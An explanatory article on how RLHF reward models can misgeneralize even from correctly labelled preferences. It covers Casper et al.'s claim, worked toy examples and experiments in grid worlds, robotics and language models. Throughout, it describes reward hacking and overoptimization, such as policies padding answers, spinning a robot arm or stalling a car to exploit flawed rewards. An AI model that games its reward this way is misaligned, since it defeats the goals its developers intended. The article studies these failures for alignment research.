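# Reward model misgeneralization in reinforcement learning from human feedback: the claim of Casper et al. (2023)

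## What Casper et al. claim about reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems towards goals that people can recognise more easily than they can write down. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a good backflip, but most people can pick the better of two attempts. RLHF turns many such judgments into a numerical score, then trains the system to raise it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, on Atari games and simulated robots, and ChatGPT later made it famous. RLHF is now one part of post-training, the further training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

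The reward model produces the score, and everything the system learns in the last stage of RLHF depends on it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model can learn the wrong thing even when every human judgment it was trained on was correct.

### The three steps of RLHF

In the first step, developers collect feedback by sampling outputs from a model and asking people to judge them. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better; an answer took three to five seconds. For a chatbot, the pair is usually two answers to the same prompt. In Casper and colleagues' formal version, the evaluator has desires consistent with some reward function, and the feedback depends on the evaluator, the outputs shown and random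 noise.

In the second step, developers fit a reward model to those judgments. They need one because reinforcement learning takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone can pay people to watch. Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback on less than 1% of their agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest by extrapolating. Those extrapolated scores can be wrong even when the human labels are correct.

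The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write $r(x, y)$ for the reward of output $y$ given prompt $x$. The probability that an evaluator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

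The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Similarly, the gap in Elo points between two chess players estimates the chance that one beats the other. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by imagining a judge who perceives each output's reward plus a random error and picks the output with the larger total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula.

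For language models, developers commonly take an existing model and add a small layer that outputs one number. They then adjust its parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $y_w$ is the output the evaluator preferred and $y_l$ the one the evaluator rejected. The loss on a pair is small when the preferred output scores well above the other (about 0.13 for a gap of 2) and large when the order is wrong (about 2.13 for the same gap the other way round). Developers often add a penalty that keeps the parameters from growing too large. Christiano and colleagues used the common version, a penalty on the squares of the weights.

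The third step trains the policy, the system that produces the outputs, to score highly on the reward model. The standard objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the model before this step, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by $e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. An output that the reward model overrates therefore becomes more common, and the effect grows exponentially with the size of the error.

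### What counts as a correct label

A label is correct if the evaluator's true reward is higher for the output recorded as preferred than for the other output.

Christiano and colleagues ran experiments with human contractors and with a synthetic oracle, a program that had access to the task's real reward and always chose the clip with the higher reward. But for humans, their algorithm assumed a 10% chance of answering at random.

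Correctness in this sense is a fairly weak requirement. An evaluator with bad values can label correctly, because the standard is that evaluator's own reward. A correct label also doesn't record how much better the winning output was, or what made it better. A dataset with only correct labels can still leave out whole kinds of comparison.

Perfect labels, as defined above, don't quite fit the Bradley-Terry model, which treats preferences as noisy. At a reward difference of 2, the model predicts that the worse output will win 12% of the time, but with perfect labels it never wins. As a result, if some reward ranks every training pair correctly, the loss keeps falling as the scores spread further apart, and something else, such as the penalty on the weights, has to set their scale.

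### The survey and its claim

Casper and thirty-one colleagues published their paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In their online announcement, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, they describe it as a survey of over 250 papers. They sort the problems of RLHF by whether they arise at the human feedback, reward model or policy step. A shorter fourth group covers problems that come from training the reward model and the policy together.

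Casper et al. also mark each problem as tractable or fundamental. A tractable problem is one that better methods could address within RLHF. Overcoming a fundamental one would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF, so developers must either avoid RLHF or compensate with other safety measures. Among the feedback problems, evaluators' careless mistakes count as tractable, while their inability to judge very difficult tasks counts as fundamental. Casper et al. call the distinction soft and concede that some cases are marginal.

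Casper et al. claim in section 3.2.2 that reward models "can misgeneralize to be poor reward proxies, even from correctly-labeled training ...". A proxy here is a quantity that developers optimise because they cannot optimise the real goal directly. Section 3.2, on the reward model, also covers two other problems. Section 3.2.1 deals with misspecification, since a single reward function may be the wrong way to represent one person's values, let alone a society's. Section 3.2.3 deals with the difficulty of evaluating reward models when nobody knows the true reward.

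In the words after the comma, Casper and colleagues assume correct labels for the sake of argument, though they do not believe that real labels are all correct. Their section 3.1 covers what goes wrong with human feedback, and elsewhere they cite agreement rates of only 63% to 77% among annotators and between annotators and researchers. Disagreement need not mean error, since two people can have different true rewards, but rates like these make a dataset without errors hard to imagine. Assuming correct labels isolates a different fault. If the claim holds, a company could remove every labelling mistake from its data and still end up with a reward model that scores some outputs wrongly.

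The claim is also only that reward models "can" misgeneralize, so one convincing case would make it true. It doesn't specify how often this happens in practice or how much damage results. Determining whether the problem matters for deployed systems requires further evidence.

The authors support the claim in three sentences, citing four works, one mathematical and three experimental:

- Many different reward functions can fit the same feedback, even with unlimited data.
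- Reward models can compute their scores from unexpected features that merely happen to be present, can mistake correlates for causes, and tend to do badly on outputs unlike those in training.
- Some reward-learning algorithms produce reward models that fail when developers use them to train a new agent from scratch.

The first of these points concerns what can be determined from data in principle, and would hold for any learner. The second describes how actual trained models behave. The third reports a symptom, which does not by itself identify the cause. Casper et al. labeled the problem tractable in the first version of the paper and fundamental in the revised one.

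Section 3.2.2 pairs this problem with reward hacking, in which a policy scores highly on the reward it is given but does badly on the intended goal. Reward hacking happens when a policy is trained hard against an imperfect reward model and exploits its errors. Misgeneralization is only one of the causes Casper et al. list for these errors. A reward model can also differ from its evaluators because of misspecification, or because real training never fully minimizes the loss. Reward hacking alone is therefore poor evidence of misgeneralization, since a policy can exploit an error in the reward model whatever its cause.

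Like Casper et al., Pitis (2023) treats reward misgeneralization as a separate category. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models*, a preliminary workshop paper from the same year, independently sorts the failures of learned reward models into model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralization. The agreement between the two surveys suggests that researchers found the other two categories too narrow to cover misgeneralization, but it doesn't show how common misgeneralization is.

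### A worked example

A toy case with two features is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose each answer has a quality and a length, both measured in arbitrary units, and the evaluator cares only about quality:

$$r_{\text{true}} = 2 \times \text{quality}.$$

Suppose also that in every training pair the preferred answer is better by 1 in quality and longer by 1. This is plausible because more thorough answers are often longer. Every label is correct. Length is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the preferred answers in the training data but is not why the evaluator prefers them.

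If the fitted reward has the form $a \times \text{quality} + b \times \text{length}$, the preferred answer scores $a + b$ higher than the other answer in every training pair. The true reward has $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, which gives a difference of 2, but any other weights that sum to 2 give the same difference. A reward with $a = 0$ and $b = 2$ ignores quality, yet it has the same training loss as the true reward. A million more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish the two rewards.

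Something other than the data has to choose, and in this example it is the penalty on squared weights. Among all the weights that sum to 2, the smallest value of $a^2 + b^2$ comes from splitting the total evenly, so the fitted reward has $a = b = 1$. (In the full calculation the sum itself depends on how strong the penalty is. Adding about $0.06 \times (a^2 + b^2)$ to the average loss gives a sum of exactly 2. A stronger or weaker penalty would shrink or stretch both weights, but they would stay equal.)

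The fitted reward ranks all the training pairs correctly, and it would do the same on any held-out test pairs from the same source. The policy then produces something new, a padded version of an answer that is worse by 1 in quality and longer by 3.

| Comparison | Quality difference | Length difference | True reward: difference and probability | Learned reward: difference and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
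| Preferred against rejected answer, in training | +1 | +1 | +2, 0.88 | +2, 0.88 |
| Padded against original answer, new | −1 | +3 | −2, 0.12 | +2, 0.88 |

On the new comparison, the learned reward gives the padded answer a 0.88 probability of being preferred, while the true reward gives it 0.12. The learned reward therefore ranks the two answers in the wrong order, with the same confidence as in training.

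The mistake also doesn't depend on the exact split between the weights. If they sum to 2, any length weight above 0.5 ranks the padded answer first, so a reward model could be fairly close to the true reward and still rank this pair wrongly.

The third step of RLHF then shifts the policy toward the worse, padded answer. With $\beta = 1$, the solution given by Zeng and colleagues multiplies the odds of that answer relative to the original by $e^2$, or about 7.4, whereas training on the true reward would have divided them by the same factor. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5, which lets the policy move more freely, raises the factor to about 55.

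Real reward models are neural networks with no explicit weight for length, and quality and length are not perfectly correlated in real data, so the data usually contain some evidence about which one matters. The squared-weights penalty represents whatever makes a given network settle on one fit over another, and a real network may not split the credit evenly. The pattern also appears outside this simplified example. Lambert lists length bias among the known difficulties of RLHF, and *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports learned rewards in simulated robot tasks that scored well on test comparisons but produced poor behaviour when used to train policies.

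One more kind of comparison would have settled the toy case. If the training data had also included comparisons between padded answers and their originals, a reward that matched the true probabilities on both kinds of pair would have needed $a + b = 2$ and $a - 3b = 2$, and the only solution is $a = 2$, $b = 0$. But the evaluators could judge only the answers they were shown, and no model had written the padded one at the time.

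## Why correct labels can still produce a wrong reward

In the quality-and-length example, the reward model ranked a padded answer first even though every label was correct. Whether this also happens outside a toy case depends on three premises. Casper and colleagues don't list them, but each work they cite is relevant to at least one.

1. Many reward functions fit the training comparisons equally well, or almost equally well.
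2. Training settles on one of these functions because of the learner's built-in preferences, such as its architecture or its starting weights, and not because that function is true.
3. The policy then moves towards outputs on which the candidate functions disagree.

The argument needs all three premises. If the learner happened to favour true rewards, it would do fine despite the ambiguity, and if the policy stayed close to the training outputs, it would rarely run into the reward model's mistakes. Casper and colleagues write in section 3.4 of the survey that reward models are typically inaccurate away from their training data and that the policy will learn to go exactly there.

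### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Casper and colleagues say that the first premise holds "even in the limit of infinite training data". They cite *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), a mathematical paper about what different kinds of data can reveal about a reward function. A reward function is partially identifiable if other reward functions would have produced the same data, so no amount of that data can show which one is true.

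An agent acts in an environment with finitely many states. At each step, it takes an action $a$, moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, and earns a reward $R(s,a,s')$. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. An evaluator compares stretches of behaviour by their total reward. The comparisons can be error-free or have Boltzmann noise, meaning the evaluator follows the Bradley-Terry formula and makes more mistakes when the totals are close.

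| Data, in unlimited supply | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behaviour (Theorem 3.8) | Only the reward for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes (Theorem 3.9) | Potential shaping, and the reward for steps that no episode reaches |
| Error-free comparisons of any stretches (Theorem 3.10) | At least the scale of the reward and the reward for impossible steps; in some environments, the sizes of rewards beyond their order and sign |
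| Error-free comparisons of whole episodes (Theorem 3.11) | At least potential shaping, scale and unreachable steps; possibly more |
| Error-free choices between gambles over episodes (Theorem 3.12) | Potential shaping, scale and unreachable steps |

Potential shaping gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$ and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode, each step subtracts what the previous step added, so the discounted total changes only by $-\Phi$ of the starting state. If $\Phi$ is the same for all starting states, every episode's total shifts by the same amount, and neither the comparisons between episodes nor the best policy changes. Language-model reward models have a simpler version of this freedom. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, adding a constant to the score of every answer to a given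 prompt leaves all comparisons between those answers unchanged.

Much of the ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues find that, for most kinds of data, the remaining ambiguity makes no difference to an agent that optimises the learned reward in the environment the data came from.

The exception they name is error-free comparisons, which is what "correct labels" means here. Error-free comparisons can contain less information than noisy ones, because the size of a reward gap can be inferred only from how often the evaluator gets the comparison wrong.

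Suppose three episodes are worth 0, 1 and 10. Error-free comparisons give only their order, so a reward that values them at 0, 9 and 10 fits the comparisons just as well. Let the agent choose between an action that always leads to the middle episode and a gamble that leads to the best or the worst with equal chances. The gamble is worth 5 on average under both rewards. The agent should take it, since the middle episode is worth only 1, but an agent that maximizes the other reward would choose the middle episode because that reward values it at 9.

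It's less clear how much this matters for a chatbot. Finding the single best answer to a prompt requires only ranking the answers correctly. But the standard RLHF objective balances reward against distance from the reference model, and that trade-off depends on how much the answers differ in reward.

The guarantees get weaker when a developer learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another, such as when a robot moves from a simulator to a real kitchen. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability and gets a reward of 1 either way. A reward of 11 for reaching A and −9 for reaching B has the same average, so an expert's behaviour would look the same under both. If the action leads to A nine times out of ten in the new environment, its average is 9 under the second reward instead of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 that changing the reward in this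 way can give any value to every action whose consequences differ between the two environments.

That theorem covers demonstrations and other data that can be computed from an agent's action values. It doesn't fully apply to comparisons, because an evaluator who sees the agent reach A once and B once can say which was better. According to the results in the table, noisy comparisons leave the reward undetermined in a harmful way only on steps that were impossible or never reached in the old environment. There is no guarantee for those steps. Skalse and colleagues note that if the new environment has very different reachable states, the learned reward there will mostly depend on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some fits over others. Much the same applies to a kind of answer that nobody ever sampled.

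The phrase about infinite data is therefore true, but it supports the claim less than it seems to. The theorems assume an evaluator who compares every possible pair many times and behaves exactly as modeled. Under those assumptions, noisy comparisons would leave no harmful ambiguity about the reward in the original environment, and error-free comparisons would cause harm mainly where outcomes depend on chance. The quality-and-length example is more worrying because the comparison that matters is missing however large the dataset grows.

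### Which reward the learner picks

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) give a simple example of a model learning a wrong reward in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a neural network to predict reward in a small grid world, where an agent earns 1 for covering a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The network received pictures of the grid before and after each step.

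The intended rule is to find the goal in the first picture, then check whether the agent covers it in the second. The network instead learned to output 0 if a goal is visible in the second picture and 1 if none is. The two rules always agree on the training data because there is only one goal, and it disappears from view exactly when the agent stands on it.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed this with handmade pictures. When they removed the goal, the network's output was close to 1. When they put in two goals and placed the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0, and with many goals it was a large negative number. The network's rule is arguably the simpler of the two, since it needs only one picture.

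But the wrong reward still trained good policies. In a second environment with goals in both corners, the learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise. Reaching a goal therefore still earned more than not reaching one, and the policies earned almost the same true reward as policies trained on it. The disastrous case that Michaud and colleagues described was hypothetical. If touching an object removed all the goals, the learned reward would send the agent straight to that object.

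They found a similar shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the learned reward depended mostly on the score display. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful, so the learned reward depended on the position of the ball instead. Without the display, a policy trained on the learned reward got 58% of the return of a policy trained on the true reward in Seaquest (540 against 934), but only 35% in Breakout (90 against 259). Finding a spurious feature in a reward model is therefore a poor way to predict how badly a policy will do.

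These networks learned from the true reward values rather than from preferences. Such values contain no label errors and give more information than comparisons would, yet the networks still learned the wrong rule. The experiment did not directly test training on correct preference labels.

### Where the policy goes

Tien and colleagues tested correct preference labels. They started with a well-trained policy for each simulated task and replaced 0% to 100% of its actions with random ones, in steps of 20%. For the largest dataset, they collected 324 runs and labeled every pair using the task's true reward, which gave 52,326 error-free comparisons. They then trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to train a policy.

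In Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a patient's arm.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success rate: policy from learned reward / from true reward | Score under the learned reward: same two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% / 82.7% | 45.0 / 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% / 99.0% | 277.2 / 124.0 |
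| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% / 97.0% | 16.6 / 10.3 |

The last column shows that the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one in all three tasks. The low success rates were therefore caused by errors in the learned reward, rather than by a failure of reinforcement learning to optimise it.

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun it very fast. In the training runs, high speed was weakly correlated with high reward, but no run contained spinning like this. The reward model correctly rated a folded arm below a successful reach in ordinary examples of both, but it rated a folded, spinning arm far above either.

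The Feeding policy moved the spoon towards the patient's head and sometimes behind it. The true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The reward model had the right input to compute this distance, but it learned to use the signed difference along one axis instead, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth. The two measures agree when the spoon approaches from the front, as it did in nearly all the training runs.

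More data of the same kind helped much more in Feeding than in Reacher. With 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons, the success rate rose from 6% to 44% to 60% in Feeding and from 4% to 5% to 10% in Reacher. HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot has to run, was an exception. Its reward models trained on the two larger datasets were more or less right, and Tien and colleagues attributed the remaining poor performance to the reinforcement learning. They think the task was easier because its true reward depends almost entirely on one feature, forward speed.

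These results support only the looser form of the premise, that many rewards fit the data nearly equally well. When Tien and colleagues removed the inputs irrelevant to the true reward in Reacher, accuracy on unseen pairs rose slightly. The comparisons therefore contained some evidence against the wrong reward, but too little to outweigh whatever drew the network to the shortcut. Developers face the same practical problem either way, because a reward model with 97% accuracy looks finished.

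McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of reusing a reward model in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They first trained an agent and a reward model together. The agent produced behaviour, a simulated evaluator compared it, and the reward model was updated. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

In HalfCheetah the new agents often did badly. The longer the first agent had trained between rounds of comparisons, the better it performed and the worse the new agents performed, even though the number of comparisons stayed the same. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a skilled first agent fills the dataset with good behaviour, so the reward model learns little about the poor behaviour that every new agent starts with.

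A smaller experiment shows the mechanism in a 20-by-20 grid with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The first agent mostly stayed inside, so the comparisons hardly covered the outside room, and single reward networks scored some outside cells higher than any inside cell. Some new agents trained on these networks earned almost nothing, while others beat the first agent. Every new agent trained on the average of five networks did at least as well as the first. The networks made different errors in the outside room, and averaging reduced them.

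This result fits the argument well, but it doesn't test correct labels alone. McKinney and colleagues drew their labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, so some were wrong. The first agents also did well throughout, so the failure matters mainly to people who want to reuse the reward model. Someone who only needs a policy for the training environment can keep the first agent and discard the reward model.

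### Evidence from language models

Robots and grid worlds differ from chatbots. The closest thing to a language-model experiment with correct labels comes from Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*. They built a reward model on the small language model Gemma-2b and trained it to prefer the odd one out in lists of five foods, where four belong to one category and one does not. They used five categories (desserts, fruits, sauces, vegetables and snacks), with 100 foods and 1,000 training lists per category. They trained the reward model on lists from one category and then tested it on lists from another.

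The labels are correct by construction, apart from a few overlaps (cookies appear under both desserts and snacks). But a model that has only seen lists of fruit can do well with the rule "not a fruit", which is useless on a list of sauces. Average accuracy over the 20 pairs of categories was 31.8%, compared with 20% for guessing. It ranged from 9.1% for models trained on fruits and tested on snacks to 70.8% for models trained on vegetables and tested on fruits.

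Wu and Choudhury think the reward model probably learned "not the source category", but they do not claim to have shown it. The results fit this explanation only in part. If a model followed "not a fruit" exactly and judged a list of four snacks and one other food, the odd food would be a fruit a quarter of the time, and the model would rank it last. Otherwise nothing on the list would be a fruit, and the model would pick at random. It would therefore pick the odd food 15% of the time, about half the actual average. The good transfer between fruits and vegetables would make sense if the model had learned something broader, like "not fresh produce". Whatever the exact rules were, they mostly did not amount to finding the odd one out.

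Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL, also gives the reward model unlabelled lists from the new category. A second part of the network measures the distance between the model's internal representations of the two categories, and training reduces that distance while the reward model learns from the original labels. Average accuracy rose to 55.9%, with an improvement for all 20 pairs. The same base model could therefore get closer to the intended rule with no new labels, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the original failure. However, the experiment tested only the reward model, using new lists that Wu and Choudhury chose themselves rather than lists found by a policy.

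Eisenstein and colleagues studied that step in 2023, using real human preferences and models that are small by today's standards. They pretrained the language model T5 five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained five reward models from each version, again changing only the seed. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On summarising Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

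The 25 reward models diverged once they had to select outputs. When two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 candidate answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement. The human labels surely contained errors, but all the reward models for a task learned from the same labels, so label errors can't by themselves explain why the models diverged. The different seeds caused the divergence, which is what one would expect if the data fit more than one reward and the learner's starting point determined which one it learned.

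Averaging five reward models from different pretraining runs helped. On the Reddit task, summaries selected using the average beat those of the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. But some errors were common to all five. In a dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favour them. After reinforcement learning against the average, about half of the policy's answers contained lists. Averaging did not correct this error because all five reward models favoured lists.

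Later work finds similar variation in scores and similar preferences in newer models, but the results are harder to interpret. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that when ten reward models with the same Gemma base and training data scored identical answers, the variance of their scores ranged from 3 to 14. Some of that variance may be harmless, because each model can add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt without changing how it ranks the answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models favoured the more structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time when its other features were kept as similar as possible. Annotators may have liked structure too, so this result doesn't show whether the reward models made an error or learned the annotators' preference.

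The clearest recent evidence on the learner's built-in preferences comes from Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They examined how ten leading open reward models scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama tended to give higher ranks to words about individual achievement and freedom, and those built on Google's Gemma to words about love and friendship. When one developer trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same preferences, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama model and "Love" for the Gemma model.

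Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. The difference appeared again and persisted when they varied the amount of data. They traced it to the probabilities that the base models assigned to these words before any preference training. Neither answer is a mistake in itself, since no one had recorded what the evaluators thought about freedom and love. But an evaluator who prefers one to the other would disagree with one of the two reward models.

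## How it differs from misspecification, label noise, overoptimization and goal misgeneralization

A chatbot can pad its answers even when its reward model generalizes well. The reward model may have had no measure of quality, the evaluators may have made mistakes, or the chatbot may have learned to pad despite a correct reward. None of these problems occurred in the quality-and-length example, where the reward model credited length only because the better answers were also longer. Small changes to the example produce the other failures.

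### Misspecification

A reward is misspecified if its form, its inputs or the assumed model of the human cannot express what people want. To isolate this fault, suppose the data now include the missing comparisons between padded answers and their originals, and every label is correct. The reward model's inputs leave out quality, however, so the reward can only be $b \times \text{length}$. The preferred answer is longer by 1 in the ordinary pairs and shorter by 3 in the new ones, so a positive $b$ gets all the new pairs wrong and a negative $b$ gets all the ordinary pairs wrong. Adding a measure of quality to the inputs would fix this, but adding more data would not.

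This failure is visible in training. But if the training data contained only the ordinary pairs, length alone would fit every label, and nobody would notice the missing input.

The other kind of misspecification concerns people's values. Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer thorough answers, 40% prefer short ones, and all label correctly by their own standards. Casper and colleagues point out that a single reward function has to rank one style above the other, so the majority wins. They also cite a proof that yes-or-no preferences cannot identify a mixture of reward functions without additional context. The fix is to record who prefers what, or to train more than one reward model.

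Tien and colleagues tested missing inputs in their robot feeding task by hiding information about the food from the reward model. Policies trained on the resulting reward brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. They succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had all the relevant inputs. The 97.3% is far above the 60.3% in their main experiment, so only the comparison within this test is informative. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without any information about the food, so the missing input harmed the reward model, not the policy.

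"Misspecification" often means instead that a person wrote down the wrong reward formula. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied nine hand-written proxy rewards in four simulated environments. In one, a policy controls a car joining a motorway, and the designers want short commutes but reward high average speed. Small policies merged normally, but larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic fast and left the car's passengers stuck. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly as the policy network grew. These experiments used no labels or learned reward models, so they are evidence about how policies respond to a bad reward, regardless of its cause.

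The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses "misspecified" even more broadly, for any reward that fails to preserve the true order of preferences. That would include every misgeneralized reward model. This definition makes sense when the concern is the policy, which is trained on a wrong reward either way, but it doesn't distinguish a reward model that could not have learned the right reward from one that could have but didn't.

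### Label noise

Label noise means that recorded preferences differ from the evaluator's true preferences because of error or chance. An example that isolates it would include quality among the inputs again and keep both kinds of pair, but the evaluators would make mistakes.

Random mistakes do little harm here. If evaluators pick the wrong answer in 12% of pairs, the best fit is still the true reward, with a weight of $a = 2$ on quality and $b = 0$ on length. If they are wrong in 40%, $a$ falls to about 0.4, so the reward gets weaker but still doesn't depend on length.

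Mistakes that depend on length are worse. Suppose hurried evaluators are wrong in 12% of the ordinary pairs but in 60% of the padded ones, because the padding impresses them. The fit is then about $a = 1.4$ and $b = 0.6$, and the reward model scores the padded answer higher. The remedy is to fix the labels, for example by giving evaluators more time. If the evaluators were wrong in only 30% of the padded pairs, the reward model would still rank both kinds of training pair correctly, but its length weight would be about 0.29, so an answer padded by 7 instead of 3 would score higher than its original. The label noise would then cause an error that appears only on outputs outside the training data.

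Tien and colleagues found much the same in practice when they simulated four imperfect evaluators. One chose between runs using the Bradley-Terry formula, one gave less weight to the early part of each run, one skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and one flipped 10% of the labels at random. Noise made the policies worse even though accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. In the tests where they counted errors, the Bradley-Terry evaluator mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Adding more data with the same error rate seemed to make matters worse.

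They also measured how far the learned rewards were from the true reward in the feeding task, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. On the training runs, the reward learned from noisy labels was slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the runs that reinforcement learning produced, the noisy-label reward was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

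The evaluator who skipped poor pairs doesn't fit neatly in this group, because skipping a pair removes a comparison from the training data rather than mislabeling it. The damage therefore looks more like misgeneralization than noise.

The failure doesn't require label noise or missing inputs. It occurred in Tien and colleagues' main experiment, which had perfect labels and all the relevant inputs. For the itch-scratching task, they also tried adding data, enlarging the networks and removing the irrelevant inputs, but the learned reward still didn't produce a policy that could scratch.

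### Overoptimization

Overoptimization happens when further training a policy to score highly on an imperfect reward model lowers the true reward. It depends on another fault, because a policy can't overoptimize a perfect reward. It also happens during policy training, whereas misgeneralization is a property the reward model has before that training starts.

We can isolate this process by keeping the misgeneralized reward from the original example, with weights of 1 on quality and length, and changing only how hard the policy optimises it. Suppose the starting policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a better answer (quality and length both up by 1) 9.9% of the time, and a padded answer (quality down by 1, length up by 4) 0.1% of the time. A lower $\beta$ lets the policy move further from where it started. With the ordinary answer counting as zero, the formula for the best policy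 gives the following averages.

| $\beta$ | Better answer | Padded answer | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 44% | 1% | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 81% | 6% | 1.79 | 1.49 |
| 0.25 | 64% | 35% | 2.35 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 60% | 2.60 | −0.40 |

The reward model is equally wrong in every row. Moderate optimization still helps because the better answer starts out much more common than the padded one. A developer could avoid the damage by stopping at $\beta = 0.5$, without correcting the reward model.

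Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers and always marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, so every label was correct relative to the gold reward. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of the pairs and optimised against them.

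One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the table). The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

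They also considered why the reward falls. If the proxy were just the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, stronger optimization would give disappointing gains but never a decline. They expect that the decline comes mainly from answers outside the proxy's training distribution. Their example, a proxy that learns "longer is better" from data in which that happened to be true, is a case of misgeneralization. The experiment rules out label noise as the cause, but not misspecification, because every proxy was smaller than the gold model and may have been unable to represent its reward exactly.

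The same curve appears in recent systems that have no preference-trained reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward comes from rubrics, which are lists of written criteria for a good answer. In its medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an even plainer case, a question-answering system whose designers awarded points for searching, citing sources and following a format. The reward rose to about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The designers had written the reward by hand, so it could not have misgeneralized from anyone's labels.

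A wrong reward also does not always lead to overoptimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that is wrong only by a constant. Overoptimization depends on whether the errors favour the outputs that optimization makes more common. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) supports this by showing that correcting rubrics with examples of very good and varied answers delayed the decline.

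### Goal misgeneralization

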